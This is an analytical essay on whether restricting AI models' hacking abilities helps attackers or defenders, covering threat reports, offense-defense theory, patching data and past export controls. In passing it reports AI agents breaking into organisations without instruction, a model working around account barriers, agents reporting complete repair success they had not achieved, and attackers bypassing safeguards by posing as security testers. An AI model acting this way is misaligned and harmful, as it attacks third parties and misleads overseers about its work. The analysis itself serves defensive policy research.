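Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and parts of systems that required no login, rather than complex vulnerabilities. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

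Public tools that predate chatbots can guess passwords, look for exposed pages and test for SQL injection, so a novice with only a restricted model could still use them against organisations like these. The models mainly contributed persistence. Mythos 5, for example, kept trying to open a PyPI account for longer than most beginners would have. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried to get money for one. When that failed, it found an email provider that asked for neither a phone number nor payment.

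Removing only the ability to write advanced exploits would probably have prevented none of these break-ins. A filter might have done better, since it can block attacks that use only simple techniques, and Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked this behaviour. But the review covered only incidents, so it does not show how many organisations are vulnerable to such attacks. The one model that searched widely broke into one target out of about 9,000.

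### Novices

A novice can copy a public exploit, buy a ready-made attack kit or pay a few dollars to use a hosted open-weight model. The harder parts are giving an AI agent the right tools, noticing when it has gone wrong and making money from the result. For a novice, C therefore depends mostly on know-how.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to estimate what an unsophisticated attacker could do with GLM 5.3. They relied on the patch gap, the time between a fix appearing in a program's public source code and users receiving it. During that time, anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw. For each version of Firefox, they gave GLM 5.3 the information that was public when that version came out and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer.

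The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The published fix alone was rarely enough to build a working attack. In one attempt, the model used a memory flaw to read and change data inside the browser, found that other protections still blocked access to the target file, and added further stages until the attack worked. Its attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them.

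The $1,000 cost applies only to someone who already has everything in place. Ament and colleagues were skilled, and they still spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including experiments and building a realistic offline test environment. A novice would probably have given up. But someone only has to do that work once. If a criminal sold the finished setup, buyers would spend closer to $1,000, and defenders would lose most of the protection they get from attackers' inexperience.

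Anthropic has reported an apparently more direct case, in which engineers on its staff with no security training asked Mythos Preview for exploits and got working ones. This suggests that a strong enough model can make up for a lack of security knowledge, though these were professional engineers at an AI company, with an unfiltered model and colleagues who knew how to run it. Nobody gave a similar group an open-weight model, so the account is evidence that the full model is valuable to such people (F), but it doesn't show how much better the full model is than the alternative (F − A).

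Only a controlled trial can measure that difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of novices complete an attack with an unfiltered model, 45% with an open-weight model and 10% with only a search engine. The open-weight model is the best alternative, so the unfiltered model's uplift is 15 percentage points. Comparing the unfiltered model only with the search engine would give 50 points and overstate what a restriction could prevent.

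The results from AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI all come from models working alone. Heldt and colleagues say that by "help" they mean what a system does by itself, not an improvement in human performance. These tests become more relevant to novices as agents need less supervision, but they don't measure how well a person chooses the target, sets up the agent and decides whether its answer makes sense. The argument that novices lose most from restrictions therefore rests on a reasonable guess about how difficult novices find those tasks.

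### Organised criminals

Criminal groups can buy most of what a restricted model would withhold. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a black market of attack-tool shops, payment services, and access brokers, who sell entry to networks that someone has already broken into. A gang that buys access to a company's network doesn't need an exploit to get in. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of this economy, but that private AI could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. One person could then supervise teams of hacking agents throughout an intrusion.

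If Saxe is right, withholding exploit writing from one model would hinder these groups little, while a privately run agent that does everything moderately well would help them a lot. An experienced group can also get more out of a weaker model. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testers understate the risk when they judge a model without the tools and control software around it. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* gives a practical example, in which the open-weight GLM 5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of ten penetration-testing scenarios. The scenarios were based on flaws that the paper's authors had found, including one that had allowed account takeovers at a major American bank.

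AI companies' threat reports still show criminals using leading hosted models. In August 2025 Anthropic described someone who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for keeping it private. Microsoft reported in February 2025 that a group it calls Storm-2139 had used stolen customer credentials to get into hosted AI services and resold that access. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers were mostly adding AI to their old methods to work faster, not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

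These reports are biased because a company sees mainly what happens on its own service. If a gang runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server, no developer receives its requests, and investigators may have to seize the server or find traces of the model in the malware to learn which model the gang used. A report may be full of Claude cases because criminals prefer Claude, or only because Anthropic looked at Claude. The number of banned accounts can also rise because detection improves.

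Attackers can also break into a restricted model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and kept using it regularly. A person familiar with the matter said the group had not used it for cybersecurity. Criminals who got in the same way would have had the full cyber capabilities that vetting was meant to keep from them.

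### State groups

Intelligence services can write exploits themselves or buy them from specialist companies, so they depend little on any one model. But skilled staff are scarce even in governments, and a strong model lets the same staff attack more targets.

One case suggests that attackers value the leading hosted models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The operators got the model to help by pretending to work for a security company testing defences. Booz Allen calls it the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. The group could have used an open-weight model without exposing its activity to an American company, yet it chose Claude. Open-weight models were further behind the leading hosted models then than they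 were by mid-2026, so the same group might choose differently now. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous attack tools against several government bodies in an Asian country.

David Bianco goes further in his Cisco Talos article on the "safety penalty," claiming that after AI companies banned state-sponsored attackers, the attackers "simply moved their research to self-hosted, unconstrained models." He cites no source and names no group. To confirm the claim, an investigator would have to trace a particular group from a banned account to a model on its own machines.

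The closest public case supports only part of Bianco's claim. Google reported in November 2025 that APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, had carried out a real operation with malware that uses Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to write commands. But the malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the group was not hosting the model itself, and Google did not say that APT28 had moved to Qwen because of a ban. Bianco's claim is plausible, since state groups have the means and a good reason to hide their work, but it is still an inference about what they would sensibly do.

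Restricted models can also be used to build unrestricted ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that its developer, Z.ai, had trained it on those models' answers. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the suspicion is correct, a developer that lets the public use a skill may also be helping to create the alternative. Blocking or removing the skill would then slow down competitors as well as attackers, because refusals and poor answers are of little use for training another model.

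### How to tell whether a restriction worked

A restriction can stop attackers, slow them down or send them to another model. A closed account looks the same in a threat report in all three cases. Distinguishing them would require finding out what banned users did next. AI companies could share identifying details of the accounts they close, such as payment records, server addresses and distinctive malware, and check whether the same people reappear elsewhere. Police who seize a criminal server could record which models were on it and when the group installed them.

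Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators follow 100 banned attackers who had each done the same amount of harm. Fifty switch to another model and do as much harm as before, 30 switch and do half as much, and 20 give up. The bans have prevented 35% of the harm, 20 points from those who gave up and 15 from those who did half as much. If nearly all of those who gave up were novices and nearly all of those who switched without loss were organised groups, this would support the argument that restrictions mainly stop beginners. The figure would still leave out attackers whom nobody caught and people who never attempted an attack because the model refused their first request.

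Black-market prices would give a second measure. If criminals pay $500 a month for stolen access to an unfiltered closed model when a hosted open-weight model costs $50, the better model must be worth at least $450 a month more to them. That premium should shrink when a strong open-weight model appears. If it shrank sharply after the release of GLM-5.3, restrictions on closed models would have lost much of their value against buyers in those markets.

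A third test is to compare attacks before and after restrictions change, looking at how many there were, how skilled they were and which models left traces. The US government took Fable 5 away from everyone for 18 days in June 2026, and developers adjust their filters with almost every release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. A single change would prove little, because many intrusions stay hidden for much longer than a few weeks and a new flaw such as React2Shell can cause a wave of attacks unrelated to AI. If attacks by unskilled people repeatedly fell when filters tightened and did not recover as those people found other models, the restrictions would be stopping attackers. If the number of attacks stayed level while traces of open-weight models became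 more common, the restrictions would mostly be moving attackers to those models.

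## Which side gains when both have the same tools

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a criminal and a hospital's security contractor may end up using the same model. In that case, restrictions hurt defenders more only if defenders gain more from the same skill than attackers do. The offense-defense balance is researchers' term for whether a given technology or level of spending helps attackers or defenders more. Most of the theory predates current models, and none of the evidence below compares a restricted model with an unrestricted one. The evidence applies to both removal and blocking, wherever a restriction keeps a skill from both sides.

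### Skill and organisation

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that attackers have no natural advantage in cyberspace, though many policymakers think they do because break-ins are so common. Slayton compares what each side gains from an operation after subtracting its costs, and finds that which side comes out ahead depends on who is attacking whom and what they want to achieve.

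The main example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment. Slayton estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and set the programme back by less than three months. The biggest expense was learning how Iranian engineers ran their centrifuges, knowledge that people seldom store on computers. A model that wrote exploits for free would have removed only part of that expense. Stealing a database requires much less inside knowledge, so cheap exploits would help a thief more than a saboteur.

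Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* also treats organisational ability as a large part of the balance. A complex system has more flaws than its owner can find, which helps attackers. But the owner has complete access to the system, can check for common errors before release and can update it regularly. Slayton blames most failures of defence on poor management. If that is still true, organisations with the same model will gain very different amounts from it, depending on whether they install the fixes.

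In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) also thinks the outcome depends on who adopts AI and how fast. Saxe expects defenders to do well because they outnumber attackers, own far more computing hardware and can check software before releasing it. But these are totals for all defenders, and a small clinic can't use a bank's staff or hardware.

*Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain from automation than attackers because attacks require creative deception. The Hugging Face intrusion makes this argument harder to believe, because AI agents carried it out without anyone telling them to attack the company.

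### When more searching helps defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. They model a search for zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. If the two searches are independent, the number of zero days the attacker can expect is:

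Zero days = A × (N − D) / N

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the chance that the defender missed any particular flaw is 8/10, so the attacker can expect 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 zero days. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. To expect one zero day, an attacker must find two flaws if the defender has found five, but all ten if the defender has found nine.

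Defenders do better still if both sides find the same flaws. If each finds the same five out of ten, the attacker has no zero days instead of 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than human researchers do. Anthropic's tests after the June export controls provide a little evidence of such overlap, since three other models found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable. But those tests covered only flaws that one model had already found, so they do not show how much two fresh searches would overlap.

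In the model, the defender fixes each flaw as soon as it finds it. If the defender instead fixes only a share, f, of the flaws it finds, and the two sides search independently, the attacker can use A × (1 − f × D/N) flaws. The table shows the results for the same ten flaws, with an invented value of one quarter for f.

| Flaws each side finds | Independent searches, all fixed | Same flaws, all fixed | Independent searches, a quarter fixed | Same flaws, a quarter fixed |
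|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If defenders repair flaws slowly, more searching by both sides keeps helping the attacker. When both sides search independently and equally hard, the number of unfixed flaws the attacker knows about eventually falls only if defenders fix more than half of what they find. A better tool for finding flaws can therefore help defenders at a company that patches quickly and attackers at one that doesn't.

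Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Real programs change constantly, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. If tools ever let defenders do that and find most of the flaws in their systems, Garfinkel and Dafoe think the balance would decisively favour defence.

Some organisations may never reach that point. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the model to organisations that spend little on security, and notes that the model's optimistic half assumes companies will invest in defence. If only attackers invest, they gain at every level of spending.

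### Whether finding and publishing flaws pays

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asks whether looking for flaws does any good at all. Imagine a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the vendor releases a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch. Call the cost of those break-ins P. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case the attacker exploits it secretly for a while, at a cost S, before it becomes public and causes P as well. If r is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected cost of break-ins only when:

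r × (S + P) > P

If public exploitation does 100 units of harm and secret exploitation does 25 (both figures are invented), reporting a flaw is worthwhile only when r, the chance that attackers would otherwise find it, exceeds 80%. If automatic updates cut the harm from public exploitation to 10, r need only exceed about 29%. Fast patching therefore makes it worthwhile to report some flaws that attackers would probably never have found.

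In the early 2000s, Rescorla could not rule out that researchers were finding flaws at a constant rate. That would mean there were so many flaws that removing one made little difference, and that attackers seldom found the same ones as researchers. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that a later study by the research organisation RAND also suggested that rediscovery is rare, though it did not settle the question.

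AI may change both sides of the inequality. If attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, they are more likely to find the same flaws, so keeping quiet about a flaw is no longer safe. But models can also build exploits from published fixes, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox, which increases the harm from exploitation after a flaw becomes public. The first change strengthens the case for letting defenders search with the best tools, but the second means their searches help only if users install the fixes quickly.

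Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask the same question about knowledge in general. Whether publishing knowledge helps attackers depends on whether they would have got it anyway and whether they can use it. The value of publication to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much money and effort it takes to spread.

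Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and a website's owner can apply it for every visitor at once. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system.

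Some computer systems, like locks, are slow to fix. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes critical infrastructure that goes unpatched for years or decades. The equipment may have to run without interruption, the software's developer may have gone out of business, or other machines may work only with the old version. Chrome avoids this problem because it updates frequently. Knowledge of a flaw can therefore help a browser's defenders but harm the owner of a water plant.

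Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to most help people who have enough skill to use a discovery but not enough to make it. A written technique may be useless to a novice, but using an AI agent that carries out the technique requires far less skill, so releasing one could bring many novices into this group.

They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By this test, an AI developer could not justify releasing a skill just because a competitor will soon release it. But the test is less useful when some developers will release their models whatever the others decide.

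### Attack and repair in the same software

In October 2026, Heldt and colleagues reported how well seven AI systems attacked and repaired the same software. They used five nonpublic environments, each with a vulnerable program and tests for attacks and repairs. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated, and the fifth was a protocol variant they had built. Each system had up to three hours per task. Programs, not other language models, graded the results from 0 to 1, and a repair also had to keep the software working.

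| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. In environments C and D0, no repair earned any credit, although some attacks did.

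Four systems did much better at attack than at repair, including Claude Opus 5, which scored 0.600 at attack and 0.217 at repair. The best repair score, 0.315, came from GLM-5.3, which any defender could download. Three systems did better at repair than at attack, but only because their attack scores were so low. Their repair scores were just 0.200 to 0.233. Two of the three were OpenAI systems, and refusals may explain some of their low attack scores, since OpenAI's public and Daybreak Blue versions decline most advanced attack requests.

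In a further experiment with GPT-6 Sol under Daybreak Blue, repair led attack by 0.067 across 15 matched pairs of tasks. Without environment A, attack led by 0.167, so the overall result depended on which software the researchers included.

#### Flaws that were already public

Heldt and colleagues also tested three older systems on 209 publicly known memory flaws. An attack counted as successful if its input reproduced the flaw's observable signs, which is closer to a proof of concept than to a full exploit. A repair counted as successful if the patched program could be built and the signs disappeared.

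| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 | −18.0 to −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 | −38.0 to −6.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 | −1.8 to +15.1 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were better at attack than repair. GPT-5.3-Codex was better at repair, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so it may be due to chance. The intervals account for the fact that many of the flaws came from the same projects.

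GPT-5.5 made 40 more successful attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more successful repairs. If later models improved in the same way, attackers would gain more than defenders, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The type of flaw mattered too. Opus 4.7 triggered all 20 flaws in which a program used memory after releasing it, but repaired only 11. In separate cryptography tasks, repair led in both environments, by 0.596 and 0.204. A developer's answer to whether a model favours attackers would therefore depend on the kind of software tested.

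#### Why the two scores are hard to compare

An attack score of 0.6 and a repair score of 0.3 do not mean that a model is twice as good at attack, because the researchers scored the two roles under separate rules and gave partial credit for different achievements. If they had given more credit for a repair that stopped the original exploit but missed a variant, repair scores would have risen without any change in the models. On the 209 public flaws, each attempt was scored only as a success or a failure, but the tasks still differed. The attacker had to trigger a flaw, while the defender had to remove it and produce a program that could be built.

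Some of this difference exists outside the test. An attacker needs only one route that works, while a repair has to close every route without disrupting the people who use the program. The attacker also finds out at once whether an exploit worked, but a defender may not know that a patch is faulty. In a sample of the nonpublic repairs, agents that reported complete success had earned less than full credit in nine of 12 cases. Defenders who trust such reports could stop looking for a flaw that is still open.

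The study also tests only one kind of defence. A real defender can disconnect a machine, restrict an account or catch the intruder later.

#### The 115 wins in 117 rounds

In another experiment, an attacking agent and a defending agent took turns on the same program. The attacker could read each patch and look for a way around it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender submitted changed code.

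An attacker's win did not always mean a successful exploit, because the attacker also won if the defender's patch stopped the program from building or working properly. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in enough detail to establish what had happened to the patch. In one of these, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit, and the attacker then read the patch and bypassed it.

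The rounds were also not independent, because the same agents continued from one round to the next, remembered what had happened and worked on the software as the last round had left it. If a defender accidentally broke a program's login page in the first round and didn't notice for nine more, the attacker would win ten rounds because of one mistake. Environment A supplied 49 of the 117 rounds, so the total depends heavily on a few long contests.

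A different measurement gives a better idea of how often repairs are incomplete. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 periods in which the defender's code stayed the same and the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of them, or 18%, at least one other exploit succeeded. These periods are not independent either, some cover half-finished work, and the results cover only the exploits the researchers tried. Still, they suggest that incomplete repairs are common but not almost universal.

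### Patching

Even a perfect repair doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws listed as fixed and 4,866 more that had been sent to maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because the ledger may not include every repair. Some maintainers may also have had little time to respond. But in the ten-flaw example, defenders needed to fix more than half of the flaws they found before extra searching could help them.

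Attackers will probably never use most of these flaws. At the 1% rate of exploitation that VulnCheck found for AI-discovered flaws, only about 49 of the 4,866 would be exploited, and a model that couldn't identify them would leave maintainers with little basis for deciding what to fix first. The rate also reflects how much work an exploit used to take, and it could rise as AI makes exploits easier to write.

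Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that defence now depends mainly on how much organisations fix, because finding flaws has become easy. The article cites Verizon's figures on flaws that attackers are known to be using. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The share they left untouched rose from 12% to 16%.

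Qualys, a security company that worked on the report, found that security teams closed individual cases about as quickly as before, but that the number of cases had grown by 78%. These figures are for 2025, so they do not include the many flaws that stronger models found in 2026. Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November update alone fixed 1,252 flaws. For each one, security teams had to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk that the fix would disrupt other software.

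AI can write patches too, and Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible ones for more than 80% of the flaws in some tests. But engineers also have to check what else a patch might break, adapt it for older versions and persuade customers to upgrade. Sistany thinks these steps are the real limit on patching, but admits that no published breakdown of costs proves it.

The flaws that remain may also be worse than average. Teams tend to do the easy repairs first, which leaves flaws that run through a program's whole design, and those are often valuable to attackers. But a flaw in how a program reads files from strangers can be both easy to fix and very useful to an attacker. A company's list of confirmed but unfixed flaws is also worth stealing, because an attacker who has it no longer needs to search for them.

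### OpenAI's "defender's window"

OpenAI accepts that attackers will eventually have strong tools and argues that defenders should use the time until then. In *The Defender’s Window*, an August 2026 post, OpenAI co-founder Brockman urged organisations to start immediately using AI to fix their systems, because open-weight models were only a few months behind. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* names two advantages defenders have in the meantime. They can give an AI agent direct access to their own code, and they can use better models than attackers can download. In its policy blueprint, OpenAI calls the advantage "potentially temporary."

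In Brockman's example, GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems with a personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. But the site was simple, and its only owner could approve every change immediately. A hospital has to make sure that a fix does not disable a scanner or a patient database.

OpenAI also describes bringing together more than 250 people to search its own systems for flaws. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day. Agents wrote all the patches, and OpenAI had to undo only 0.53% of them. This shows that a company with excellent engineers and its own leading models can repair flaws quickly. But later checks found that some patches added to the company's code had not reached all the machines that needed them.

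OpenAI sells the models it recommends, and its page invites readers to apply for Daybreak, but the head start is real. If open-weight models trail the best models by six to seven months, as Epoch AI estimated, a defender who finds a flaw with the best model today may have about 200 days before an attacker can find it with a downloaded one. If the maintainer needs 90 days to prepare a patch, it would be ready well before then.

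But much of that lead disappears when the maintainer publishes the patch, because attackers can then learn about the flaw from it. GLM 5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took 12 hours. If a user needs 43 days to install a patch and an attacker needs half a day to build an exploit from it, the user is exposed for about six weeks. Doubling the 200-day lead would not shorten that period. The lead therefore helps most with software that updates itself and least with equipment that its owners can rarely restart.

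The window also helps only defenders with access to the stronger models. A defender who is refused vetted access may have the same open-weight model as the attacker and no head start. OpenAI's argument is therefore a reason to block attackers and admit many defenders quickly. It also counts against removing attack skills from every leading model, because nobody could then use those models to confirm flaws or choose which to fix during those months.

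Brockman mentions two developments that could give defenders a more lasting advantage. OpenAI has begun training models to write much more secure code, and AI could use its skill at mathematical proof to show that a program meets its security requirements. Both would reduce the number of flaws in new software, but they wouldn't quickly help a factory that runs a 15-year-old program.

### The data that would decide the matter

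To learn which side gains, researchers would need to follow flaws from discovery to installation. For each one, they would record when a defender first found it, when the maintainer released a patch, when each affected machine received the patch and when the first working exploit appeared. They could then measure exposure:

Exposure = number of machines unpatched when an exploit appears × average days until their owners install the patch

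In an invented example, a flaw affects 1,000 machines. With older tools, an exploit appears after three weeks, when 400 machines are still unpatched, and their owners take another 30 days on average to patch them. Exposure is 12,000 machine-days. With newer tools, the exploit appears after one day, when 900 machines are unpatched, and their owners take another 20 days on average. Exposure rises to 18,000 machine-days, even though owners patch faster on average.

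The researchers would also have to count attacks on flaws that no defender had reported. Better tools should reduce these attacks by helping defenders find flaws first, and a large enough reduction could outweigh the greater exposure after patches come out.

Project Glasswing's first members got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the rest had to wait until June. Researchers could check whether the first group repaired flaws faster and suffered fewer break-ins than the rest during those weeks. The first members were probably better prepared already, so researchers should compare each organisation's results with its own earlier record.

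Software makers could also estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search the same program separately. If each team finds 50 flaws and 25 of those are found by both, the program probably has about 50 × 50 / 25 = 100 flaws, and the teams have found 75 of them. If both teams find 45 of the same flaws, the estimate falls to about 56, and the teams have found 55 of them. The teams should use different models, because two copies of one model may miss the same flaws and make the program look safer than it is.

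If attackers and defenders found mostly the same flaws, and most users had the patch before an exploit appeared, giving both sides better tools would help defenders, and restricting those tools would hurt defenders more than it helped them. If the two sides found mostly different flaws, or patches arrived late, better tools would mostly give attackers more flaws to choose from. Researchers should measure the overlap and patch timing separately for browsers, business software and industrial equipment, because an average could hide opposite results.

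## What earlier limits on hacking tools and exploit code did

Governments and security researchers argued about restricting attack tools long before AI models could write exploits. Those disputes did not involve AI models, so the evidence from them applies to blocking and removal only by analogy.

### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member writes the controls into its own law. The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western companies' surveillance products, as Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts. The members responded in 2013 by adding "intrusion software" to their controls. The term roughly means software that gets past a device's protections to extract data or run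 someone else's instructions.

Many exploits fit that description. The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and commanding intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, apparently so that researchers could keep exchanging samples. In export law, technology includes know-how, so a researcher might need a licence to explain an exploit to a foreign colleague. Officials who helped draft the controls indicated that they had never meant to cover legitimate research tools, according to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*.

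The United States proposed its version of the controls in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Many said the wording was too broad, licences would burden legitimate work and the control on development technology could cripple research, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Katie Moussouris, who later defended Fable's ability to fix insecure code, advised the US government on reforming the controls. She calls their aim "noble" in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*, but says they would stop defenders from exchanging information they need to analyse vulnerabilities and malware.

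Most of these objections were predictions, but the clearest effect came later in 2015, when HP withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Japan. HP's Zero Day Initiative sponsored such contests by buying the flaws that competitors demonstrated and immediately passing the details to the software's makers. The security news site Threatpost reported that HP could find no easy way to get licences that quickly under Japan's rules. HP had reportedly spent over $1 million on legal advice about Wassenaar, but would not confirm the figure. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, complained that Wassenaar "stops the good guys and doesn't do diddly to the bad guys," and looked for another sponsor.

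Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, removed exploits from his dissertation on bypassing a Microsoft security tool. Threatpost called the dissertation one of the few publicly reported cases of research harmed by the Wassenaar export controls. But Willcox blamed the university's ethics board as well as Wassenaar, according to The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015), so the board might have objected even without the controls.

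These cases support the first half of Ruiu's complaint, at least on a small scale. Neither provides evidence about whether spyware companies sold less to repressive governments, which would be needed to support the second half.

#### The exemptions

The United States dropped its proposal and renegotiated the controls. In December 2017 the members made three changes:

- They narrowed the wording on hardware and software to "command and control", to single out tools that can be used maliciously.
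- They exempted technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an incident.
- They exempted software that only delivers ordinary updates.

The exemption for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents depends on who receives the information and why. It covers a researcher who explains a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, but not a penetration tester who sends an attack tool abroad. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that the wording was still broad enough to worry the industry.

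The American rules took effect only on 7 March 2022, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. They include an exception that lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without a licence. Stricter conditions apply to many foreign governments and to private users in some countries, though banks, insurers and hospitals in those countries can still receive most of the items. An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission.

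The Bureau of Industry and Security predicted 170 additional licence applications a year, with total paperwork costs of $2,520. The cost estimate assumes about half an hour per application and leaves out legal advice and abandoned projects, which were the main costs in HP's case.

### Germany's law on hacking tools

In August 2007 Germany made it a crime to produce, obtain or distribute a program whose purpose is to break into computers, if the person does so to prepare for a break-in. The maximum penalty was a year in prison. The law, section 202c of the criminal code, was meant to implement an international treaty on cybercrime, but the treaty explicitly exempts tools made for legitimate security work.

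Researchers reacted to Germany's anti-hacker law before any court had interpreted it. The developers of KisMAC, a program for detecting wireless networks, and the hacker group Phenoelit shut down, according to Make's *The Hacker Tool Law in Effect*. SecurityFocus' *German anti-hacker law* (2007) reports that Stefan Esser deleted the exploit code from the website of his month-long project to publicise flaws in PHP. HD Moore, the American creator of the attack toolkit Metasploit, said "I'm staying out of Germany" in a report that Schneier quotes in *New German Hacking Law*.

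Two years later, Mark Rasch, a former US prosecutor, found no prosecutions under the new section. *German hacker-tool law snares...no-one* (Rasch, 2009) describes one investigation, over a password cracker, which the authorities dropped. Numerous security companies had announced that they were leaving Germany, but Rasch saw no decline in the spread of hacking tools there or elsewhere. He gives no figures for the companies or the tools, and some of the companies may not have left.

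Germany's Constitutional Court rejected complaints against the law as inadmissible, according to *Constitutional complaint against hackers Clause rejected* (2009), but the court also clarified what the law covers. The German justice ministry explains the ruling in a draft reform, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (2024). A program's purpose depends on what its maker or distributor intends, not on what it could do. A researcher may obtain a tool for security work even if a criminal wrote it. Penetration tests commissioned by a system's owner are also legal.

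The fear continued after the ruling. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers who find flaws often avoid contacting companies directly. Instead, they go through Germany's cybersecurity agency or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, and both receive too many reports as a result. The paper draws on three workshops and several expert interviews, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

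The tool law may not be the main cause of the fear, much of which stems from the conviction of a programmer who had found and checked a serious flaw in Modern Solution's software. Petersen and colleagues attribute the conviction to the tool law, section 202c, but heise online's *CCC* reports that it was under section 202a, which bans unauthorised access to data. Researchers can avoid breaking section 202a by getting permission, but this is hard because many requests go unanswered. In a study that Petersen and colleagues cite, more than half of the people responsible for the products never replied to a request to test them.

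The ministry's draft would exempt people who break into a system only as far as necessary to find a flaw and who intend to report it to someone who can have it fixed. It would not change section 202c. The government that took office in 2025 also promised legal certainty for researchers, but heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* describes the reform as still outstanding.

### Public tools in criminal hands

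Critics of such laws say that criminals will get the tools anyway. The history of popular tools supports this claim, but it also shows that attackers benefit from work that defenders publish. Metasploit is free to anyone. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that testers use to control machines they have broken into. Its maker screens customers, but criminals have long used cracked copies.

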